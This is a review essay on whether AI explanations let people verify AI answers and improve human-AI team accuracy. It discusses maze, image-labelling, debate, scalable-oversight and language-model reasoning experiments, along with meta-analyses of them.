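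Chen and colleagues' experiment is useful here because the warning signs in it were unusually clear. The 26 participants were mostly highly educated people with experience of machine learning. Half used census details to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half used an online biography to guess which of five professions a person had. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases in a different order with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

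For eight cases, the explanation showed how much each detail or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar people in the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The table below gives the percentage of correct decisions, calculated from the counts that Chen and colleagues report.

| | Income: AI right | Income: AI wrong | Income: all | Profession: AI right | Profession: AI wrong | Profession: all |
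|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 73 | 41 | 61 | 68 | 47 | 60 |
| With feature weights | 86 | 18 | 61 | 89 | 23 | 64 |
| With two similar people | 91 | 38 | 71 | 85 | 49 | 71 |

Showing feature weights made people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, as one would expect from a persuasive rationale. Showing examples of similar people made them accept more of the right advice and barely changed their performance when the AI was wrong. With these examples, people did better than both people working alone and the AI alone, which scored 62.5%.

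Most of the help came from seeing that the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people. This happened in 23 decisions, and the AI was wrong about the current case in all of them. Participants got 20 of these 23 right, but only 14 of the AI's other 55 errors, where at least one of the two predictions had been correct. Two wrong predictions about similar people do not prove that a third is wrong, so this was not verification in the strict sense. But the signal had no false alarms in these cases, and because the income task had only two possible answers, a person who knew the AI was wrong also knew the right answer.

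The result is evidence against a strict reading of the theory, but it is fragile. The sample was small, and Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory. No participant saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much seeing similar people added to the prediction alone. The complementarity also depends on the extra AI errors in the experiment. On a normal sample of cases, the AI was right 80.8% of the time about income and 75.4% about profession. If people responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, the earlier formula gives team scores of 80.7% and 75.8%, almost the same as the AI alone.

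Fok and Weld's other example is *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), a study in which people judged whether an AI had labelled a photograph correctly. Some users saw only the label and the AI's confidence. Others also saw up to five similar photographs from the training data, and still others saw similar photographs with boxes around the matching parts. About 60 people used each version, and half of the labels in the test set were wrong.

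On pictures of 200 bird species, users of the better of two versions with boxes rejected 53% of the wrong labels. Users with no explanation rejected 41%, and users who saw similar pictures without boxes rejected 33%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pictures chosen for their overall resemblance look convincing whether or not the label is right. The boxes may have drawn attention to details that did not match. However, users of the better version with boxes also accepted fewer of the right labels than users with no explanation, 86% compared with 90%. On pictures of everyday objects, users with no explanation did best, with 82% of their decisions correct compared with 77% and 79% for the two versions with boxes. These comparisons are rough because different versions used different AI models and therefore different images.

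Whether this counts against the theory is debatable. A user who sees stripes on every reference bird's belly but none on the bird in question has a reason to reject the label without having to trust the AI. The boxes may have made that check easier.

The complementarity in Nguyen and colleagues' study came instead from letting the AI decide the pictures it was most confident about and giving people the rest. This is a form of hybridization, which means combining human and AI answers by a rule. On everyday objects, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points over the AI alone. But the version with no explanation gained 2.5 points, from 86.1% to 88.6%, as much as the better of the versions with boxes. On birds, the average gain was almost zero. Fok and Weld therefore mark the study in their table as one where the gain also appeared without explanations.

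### What the meta-analyses found about explanations

Unlike Fok and Weld's table, the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues has a documented process for selecting studies. They registered their criteria in advance, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found 5,126 papers. They pooled 106 experiments from 74 of these papers, which gave 370 effect sizes. The averages below compare the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, so a positive number means complementarity.

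| Comparisons included | Number of effect sizes | Average effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 34 | +0.19 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | −0.21 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 |
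| AI did not show its confidence | 269 | −0.29 |

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on both and more on how people and AI divide the work. Fok and Weld could accept the same results and conclude that designers have been building the wrong explanations.

The meta-analysis cannot show which of these conclusions is right, because it recorded only whether there was an explanation, not whether anyone could use it to check the answer. If checkable explanations are rare, their benefit would be too small to detect in the average. Suppose that 5 in 29 explanations let people check, as in Fok and Weld's table, and that each of these improved the result by 0.5. The average for all explanations would rise by less than 0.1, which is within its margin of error of about 0.2 in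 either direction.

The difference in gain between decision tasks and creative tasks was statistically significant, although the gain for creative tasks was not clearly above zero. The largest difference depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Relative skill could therefore explain when complementarity occurs instead of verifiability, but the two overlap, since a person who knows birds better than the AI does can probably also recognise a wrong label. Some of the difference may also be arithmetic, because a more accurate AI leaves a person less room to help.

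Results by type of data give a rough hint about the role of checking. The average effect was 0.07 for tasks with images and −1.08 for tasks with purely numerical data. People can often check a label by looking at the picture, but a row of figures about a house or a borrower seldom shows whether the AI's answer is right. However, there were only 24 numerical comparisons, and the AI alone seems to have outperformed the person in nearly all of them. A proper test would require rating all these tasks for how easily a person could check the answer, which nobody has done yet.

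The same data suggest that complementarity is less rare than the average implies. In 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, or 44%, the combination was more accurate than both the person and the AI alone. Many of these gains were probably small or due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. If people often do better with an AI than either does alone, and explanations contribute little to this, then people are either checking answers by other means, such as looking at the picture, or benefiting without checking.

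Newer reviews give the theory some support. In the October 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues linked explanations to gains over the person alone but reported no link to complementarity. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was linked to larger gains on both measures. Only 54 of the experiments in the meta-analysis had tested the AI alone. AI agents extracted the data, and the researchers checked it with small audits.

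*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, highlights a large preregistered experiment on answers from language models. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Citations fit Fok and Weld's theory well, because readers can follow them to check the answer. Contradictions are more like the failed predictions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because they show that something is wrong without showing the right answer.

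Berger and colleagues propose a different condition, that people learn the correct answer after each case. They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included such feedback. When people had explanations, the average effect was −0.31 without feedback (148 effect sizes) and +0.30 with it (24 effect sizes). (Berger and colleagues count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original analysis lists 142.) Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference.

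They take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn to verify the AI's reliability. A person who has seen many explanations and their outcomes learns which ones tend to accompany mistakes, like the person in the 88% calculation who had learned to distrust odd-looking ones. That person is still judging how far to trust the AI, though with better information about the case at hand, so this is not verification as Fok and Weld mean it.

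The evidence for this is thin. The interval around the estimate of +0.30 includes zero, and the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in many ways besides feedback. None of them compared people who received feedback with people who did not. People can learn from feedback only if it arrives soon enough, and it helps little when the outcome is noisy or the useful clues are missing.

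## Mazes: an experiment on the cost of checking

An explanation that makes an answer checkable is of little use if people do not check, and they may not, because accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort compared with checking it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested how much this effort matters in five studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They chose mazes because they could make the maze harder, or the explanation harder to follow, while changing little else about the task.

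### Four exits and a suggested path

Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was a real way out. An AI suggested an exit, and the participant made the final choice. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The researchers simulated the AI so that exactly 80% of its answers were right. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 83.5%.

Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, or the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggestion was right, the path was valid, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall. Both versions are evidence-bearing explanations, because anyone who follows the path to the end can tell whether it works. Following a list of directions just takes much longer. (One path is enough here, unlike in Fok and Weld's three-exit maze,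 because participants did not have to compare distances.)

Participants practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI. In the main part, they got no feedback and did either 30 easy and medium mazes, with six wrong AI suggestions, or 15 hard mazes, with three. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone guessing at random would match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, so some of the measured overreliance could be accidental agreement.

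### When checking is worth the effort

The studies test a model from behavioural economics. In this model, a person can solve the maze alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and tends to choose, not necessarily consciously, the option with the best return for the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the model in words, but an example with made-up numbers shows how their predictions follow from it.

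Suppose a right answer is worth 20 points. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort and earns 16 points on average, since the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving the maze alone always works, but takes 1 point of effort if the maze is easy and 10 if it is hard. Following a drawn path takes 1 point of effort, and following written directions through a hard maze takes 6. If the path is wrong, the person has to solve the maze as well. The table shows the average return from each choice, with the best in bold.

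| Maze and explanation | Value of a right answer | Solve alone | Check the path | Accept unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no explanation | 20 | **19** | – | 16 |
| Easy, drawn path | 20 | **19** | 18.8 | 16 |
| Hard, no explanation | 20 | 10 | – | **16** |
| Hard, written directions | 20 | 10 | 12 | **16** |
| Hard, drawn path | 20 | 10 | **17** | 16 |
| Hard, no explanation | 60 | **50** | – | 48 |
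| Hard, written directions | 60 | 50 | **52** | 48 |

The person solves the easy maze alone with or without a path drawn as an explanation, so the explanation makes no difference. On the hard maze, the person accepts the AI's answer unless the path is easy to follow. Tripling the reward makes checking worth the effort even without a path. Real people differ in how much they mind effort, so one would expect the share who check to change, rather than everyone switching at once.

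More generally, let V be the value of a right answer, S the cost of solving the maze, C the cost of checking and a the AI's accuracy. Checking beats accepting if:

**C < (1 − a)(V − S)**

Checking helps only when the AI is wrong, so a more accurate AI gives people less reason to check. With a drawn path through the hard maze, the expected gain from checking is 2 points when the AI is right 80% of the time, more than the 1-point cost of checking. At 95% accuracy the gain falls to half a point, and the person stops checking. The same calculation could explain why many readers don't open the sources an AI cites.

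### What changed overreliance

The first study, with 340 people, compared showing people a drawn path with giving them no explanation. The second added 170 people who saw written directions and compared them with the people in the first study who had seen drawn paths. In the fourth, 114 people could earn a bonus for each hard maze they got right, 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

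The estimates below appear to be differences in log-odds, which are hard to picture, so the last column applies each one to a person who would otherwise accept half of the AI's wrong suggestions.

| Study | Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy mazes: drawn path instead of no explanation | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 46% |
| 1 | Medium mazes: drawn path instead of no explanation | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 29% |
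| 1 | Hard mazes: drawn path instead of no explanation | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 15% |
| 2 | Medium mazes: drawn path instead of written directions | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | 16% |
| 2 | Hard mazes: drawn path instead of written directions | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 16% |
| 4 | Hard mazes: drawn path instead of no explanation | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 | 8% |
| 4 | Hard mazes: 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 28% |

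Drawn paths clearly reduced overreliance on hard mazes, and did so again in the fourth study. On easy mazes they made no detectable difference, as the model predicts. People who saw no explanation also overrelied far less on easy mazes than on medium ones, so a path had little overreliance to remove. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction on medium mazes too, and suggest that these were not hard enough. (A chart caption in an early version of the study, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), reports a reduction on medium mazes, but the interval for that estimate includes zero.)

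The first study shows that a path helps on hard mazes, but it doesn't show that a path helps less on easy or medium ones. The intervals for easy and medium mazes both include 1.74, the estimate for hard mazes.

The comparison with written directions is the most informative for the theory of verifiability. Both explanations gave the complete path, so a patient person could have checked either. Yet at every level of difficulty, written directions were no better than no explanation. The effort needed to check an answer seems to matter, not just whether people can check it.

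The third study tested how far an explanation could reduce overreliance. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a drawn path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong suggestion, but this covers only about 45 decisions, and software that can mark where a path breaks the rules could have rejected the answer without a person's help. The result still suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

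### Putting a price on an explanation

The model could become hard to refute, because whenever an explanation failed to help, someone could argue that it had not made checking easy enough. The fifth study partly addresses this problem by measuring how much people valued explanations, separately from how often they overrelied on the AI.

The 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The first offer for doing it with an explanation was 50 credits. If a participant accepted, the next offer fell to 25, and if not, it rose to 75. Five such choices showed how much pay each participant would give up for the explanation, which was the measure of its value to them.

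People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path on a medium maze than on an easy one. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for written directions. These differences fit the model, although 19 credits were worth less than 2 cents. The differences don't show what people did with the explanations. Someone might pay for a path because it is reassuring and never check whether it crosses a wall.

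Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with an explanation that highlighted the AI's answer in the text. They saw no sign of a large effect, so they stopped early and changed the task. They suspect that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one, because many participants reported skimming or searching for key words. This is plausible, but they came to it only after the fact.

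### Did people and AI do better together?

A person who rejects a wrong exit still has to find the right one, so lower overreliance does not necessarily produce complementarity. In an exploratory analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that drawn paths made people more accurate on hard mazes than suggestions alone. But no one attempted the test mazes without the AI, and the researchers did not compare the team's accuracy with the AI's 80%. These comparisons therefore do not establish complementarity, although Fok and Weld count mazes among the tasks where explanations produced it.

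Complementary performance seems easy to reach in the maze task, though few real tasks make it this easy. Suppose a person uses the drawn path to accept every right suggestion and reject every wrong one, and after each rejection picks one of the other three exits at random. That person would score 0.80 + 0.20 × ⅓, or about 87%, which is higher than both the AI's 80% and the 83.5% that people scored alone in the pilots.

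A complete path through a maze is also an unusually good explanation, and in these studies a correct suggestion never came with a faulty path. Vasconcelos acknowledges in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

The participants were crowdworkers earning $4 for about 20 minutes, and choosing the wrong exit harmed nobody. Higher stakes should encourage checking, but professionals may have less time for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. The interface may matter too, since results in the pilots changed with features as small as a progress bar.

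### When more effort does not help

A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but enough work always reveals the exit. Other decisions are hard because two answers remain plausible however long a person looks. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied this second kind of difficulty with 200 people who read short biographies and chose which of five professions each person had. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers rated a biography as harder if people without advice disagreed about it more.

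Highlights reduced agreement with wrong predictions on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared on the hardest ones. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the difference within each group was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this pattern comes from the overall trend.

The explanations here were different from those in the maze experiment, which is why the result looks like the opposite. Highlighted words are a rationale-only explanation. A reader who can tell that a biography describes a surgeon may notice that the AI has picked out the wrong words, but a reader who is torn between surgeon and physician has nothing to compare the highlights with. A drawn path stays fairly easy to check even when a larger maze takes more effort to solve, whereas a more ambiguous biography leaves the reader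 with no reliable check, however much effort they put in.

Many everyday problems may get harder to check as they get harder to solve. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study with about 22 people, 86% felt able to verify an answer to a simple problem, but only 59% felt able to do so for a complex one.

### Making people think before they accept

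Designers can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making checking easier. These measures are called cognitive forcing functions, and in medicine they include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. One design hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked a button, another required the person to answer first before showing it, and a third imposed a 30-second wait.

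Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the key ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful participant could notice if it had missed something on the plate. The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient.

| | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong answer |
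|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but they still did much worse than people with no AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed and stayed well below the AI's 75%. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. In the formula from the first section, forcing raised q0 but lowered q1, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People also tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted a design more.

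In the cost-benefit model, forcing makes blind acceptance more burdensome without making checks any easier. It also cannot guarantee a check, since a person can spend a 30-second wait thinking about something else.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes asking people questions that they cannot answer by copying the AI. Suppose an AI has to judge whether a sports drink boosts performance in people who rarely exercise. The only trial studied trained athletes, so the AI concludes that the evidence is insufficient. A person asked only for a verdict can copy the AI's, but a person asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict must notice that the trial studied the wrong people. In Trattner's model, people check less as the AI seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, unless the question requires a check. Trattner has simulated the model but has not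 yet tested it on people.

### When a better AI makes the work worse

In the maze studies, the person who did the checking also earned the bonus, but at work the person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. The worker considers their own effort and rewards, while the employer usually has more at stake.

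In this model, a small improvement in the AI can abruptly change what the worker does. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, success is worth 8 to the worker, failure is worth −6, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone. Suppose also that the effort of doing the task is worth −1 and that this worker cannot spot the AI's errors. Working alone is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating is worth 3.1, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating is worth 3.8, so the worker delegates and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%, even though the worker has acted rationally and judged the AI correctly. A worker who was good enough at spotting errors would delegate, check and do better than before.

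Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician fully matched the experts' findings in 44.7% of cases without the AI and 39.5% with it. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI, and the model implies that they caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The drop in accuracy is only two cases, so this example is an illustration of the model rather than a test of it.

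Advice can also stop people from looking for their own information. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse an ideal reasoner who receives advice, decides how much further information to pay for and then acts. They prove that advice never makes the final decision worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, such as a patient being ill or healthy, but that it can if there are three. In their example, a treatment greatly helps severe cases, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms a third group. A doctor without advice would order tests, but advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, even when they would have led to better decisions. This measure of decision quality does not count the cost the doctor saves by skipping the tests.

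Similarly, in an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, people asked fewer follow-up questions when an AI's answers came with explanations.

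## Sentiment, logic and reading questions: when the AI only argues for its answer

When an AI draws its path through a maze, people can see if its answer is wrong. Most AI explanations are more like arguments, and an AI can give a good argument for a wrong answer. Researchers have tested such arguments on product reviews, logic questions and short stories, and have more recently tested the step-by-step reasoning that language models write.

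### A gain that the explanations did not cause

In many early studies of explanations, the AI was far better at the task than the people it advised, so explanations could raise a team's score just by making people defer to the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

The 1,626 participants each did one of three tasks. In two of the tasks, they judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, each with four possible answers. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beers, 85% on books and 67% on logic. Participants learned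 the correct answer after each case, and on the reviews they could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI's score.

Some people worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and some of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument based on a test-preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone and at the same length.

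On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw highlights on the words supporting the AI's answer scored 88%. All three tasks showed complementarity, with people and AI together beating either alone, and adding an explanation of any kind made no detectable difference.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well as those who also saw highlights. Without that comparison, the 88% would have looked like a success for highlighting. This is why Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiment, do not credit its gains to explanations.

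A person could match the participants' score on the beer reviews without checking any of the AI's answers, by using its confidence to decide when to ignore them. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, but on only 18 of the other 25. If a person accepted its answers on the confident half and judged the rest alone, with the usual accuracy of 82%, they would get 24 + 20.5 reviews right out of 50, or 89%, which is what the participants scored. However, few participants reported following such a strict rule, and reviews that were hard for the AI may also have been harder for people.

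On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects, a rise in q1 and a fall in q0 in the earlier formula, nearly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people did about 5% better with highlights than with only the AI's confidence. Most people working without the AI had judged these reviews correctly, so its mistakes were probably easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

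### Highlights that fit both verdicts

As with the film review described earlier, highlights can be accurate without proving that the AI's answer is correct. Suppose a beer review begins by praising the beer's "gorgeous amber colour", "rich caramel smell" and "smooth first sip". The AI answers "positive" and highlights those three phrases.

But the highlights would look the same whether the review ended with "I've ordered another case" or "then it turned sour and I poured the rest away". If the AI had given a bad ending enough weight to highlight it, it probably would not have answered "positive".

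One remedy is to highlight the best evidence for each verdict. Readers of this beer review would then see the conflict, but would still have to decide which side mattered more. Bansal and colleagues tried this both on every review and only on those where the AI was less confident. Neither version improved overall accuracy. Having a researcher choose the phrases by hand didn't clearly improve it either, although more people then rated the explanations as useful.

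### Arguments about stories that readers had no time to finish

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people two possible answers to each question, one right and one wrong, with an argument for each. The questions were about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. For each answer, a professional writer standing in for the AI wrote a short argument and picked one to three quotations from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong.

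The 194 readers had 90 seconds with the story and could click on a quotation to see it in the text. In the largest group of questions with reported accuracy, about half of the total, readers scored 68% with the story alone, 73% with the quotations and 72% with both quotations and arguments. The order was the same for the other questions. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Readers were also more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer.

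The quotations had the same weakness as the highlights. In one story, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is about the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quote the ship's warning that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. A reader can confirm the quotation in seconds but has to search the whole story to learn that it contains no bounty hunters.

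In a real debate, someone could point this out. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added replies to the arguments. They also allowed five minutes for each judgement, let readers decline to answer, and kept only the better half of the readers from a pilot study. Readers answered 75% of questions correctly with quotations alone. With arguments as well, they answered 73% correctly before reading the replies and 72% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant.

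### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used questions from the same collection of long texts, but let people ask a chat assistant anything about the text. The study was about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. People had five minutes for each question, too little to read the whole text. A separate group answered exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology, with no time limit, and could consult only the assistant. All questions had four possible answers.

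| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Questions about long texts |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 57 | 59 |
| Assistant alone, best method tried | 66 | 67 |
| People with the assistant | 75 | 77 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

On both tasks, people with the assistant beat its best score by about ten points and their own unaided score by much more. The experiment was small, though, with five people on each task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues left out the best person on each task, because they scored 84% and 89% alone and the study needed people who knew less than the AI. The results therefore don't show whether the assistant helps people who are already better than it is.

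Participants used different methods on the two tasks. For the long texts, they asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the text for the quotation to check that it was real. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

For exam questions, participants had no text to search, so they asked the assistant for definitions and individual facts before asking about the question itself, or restarted the conversation and asked whether each possible answer was true or false. One question was about the legal name for a deed's restriction on how buyers could divide up some land. The participant had the assistant define all the options before asking which one fitted. This breaks the problem into parts that are easier to judge, but the definitions still come from the assistant.

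Such cross-questioning can fail. One question asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a famous 1939 experiment. The right answer was authoritarian. The assistant denied in one conversation that it was laissez-faire and in another that it was authoritarian, so the participant chose democratic. The assistant contradicted itself by ranking authoritarian leadership second in one reply and last in another, but both replies ruled out the right answer.

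People also became overconfident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Was it checking, dialogue or access to the text?

Readers could consult the text in all three studies, so access alone does not explain why the assistant helped and the arguments did not. Time does not explain it either, since arguments still did not help when readers had five minutes. Feedback is also not enough to explain the difference, because people found out the correct answers in both Bowman and colleagues' study and the first study by Parrish and colleagues.

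Part of the difference comes from the studies' different baselines. Parrish and colleagues measured arguments against quotations that already contained much of the useful evidence, whereas Bowman and colleagues measured the assistant against no help. Compared with the text alone, quotations and arguments together added about 4 points in the first study by Parrish and colleagues, and the assistant added 28. The gap is still large, although readers choosing between two answers had less room to improve than readers choosing among four.

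Deference is probably another part of the explanation. The assistant was trying to help and could score 67% alone, so people who scored 49% could have gained 18 points just by accepting its best answers. In the debates, one of the two arguments was always for the wrong answer, so people had no more accurate adviser to follow. The remaining 10 points are harder to explain unless people had some ability to tell the assistant's good answers from its bad ones.

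Dialogue seems to have helped with that. A written argument contains only what its author chose to include, but a person in a conversation can ask for what is missing, such as a quotation or a definition. People got material they could check this way on the long texts. They gained about as much over the assistant's best score on the exam questions, though there they had almost nothing to check the assistant against except their own knowledge and whether its answers were consistent.

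Fok and Weld count Bowman and colleagues' study as one where explanations enabled verification, and their entry for it mentions only the long texts. This classification seems fair when the assistant gives a quotation that people can search for, though even a real quotation may not settle the answer. It is harder to defend for the exam questions. Cross-questioning can reveal that an assistant is unreliable if it contradicts itself, but a consistent assistant may be repeating a mistake. If cross-questioning counts as verification, almost any conversation does, and the theory loses much of its content.

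Fok and Weld also hold Bowman and colleagues' study to a lower standard than Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bowman and colleagues never tested people who saw only the assistant's answer and confidence, so it is unknown whether their result would hold in the same comparison. Fok and Weld also list Parrish and colleagues' study as a failure to achieve complementarity, but it is a poor test because it had no AI with its own accuracy to beat.

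### Do people catch errors in the reasoning of newer models?

A current model would do much better alone on both tasks than the assistant in the 2022 study did, leaving people less room to help. Language models now also write out reasoning with many of their answers, so people have far more argument to read.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the large preregistered experiment on language-model answers mentioned earlier. In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding links to sources instead of an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, even though people opened a link only about 28% of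 the time.

Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One argued that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Contradictions like this made people more wary.

Other studies have found that written reasoning can mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that it made people assessing tutoring more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, while highlighting had no notable effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgements together did worse than raters without help when the AI was wrong.

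Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could follow the problems but probably not solve them. They judged whether each AI answer was right, and half of the answers were. Each condition had 25 participants.

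| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Yet with full reasoning, people accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is a better result than that conclusion suggests. Palod and colleagues also conclude that only arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 13 points, such as the seven-point drop in accepting wrong answers, could easily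 be chance.

Results were more encouraging on easier problems. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95% of the time and wrongly reported errors in only 8% of the sound examples. When the model set out a plan before carrying it out, they found 57% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19% of the sound examples, although more people preferred this format than any other.

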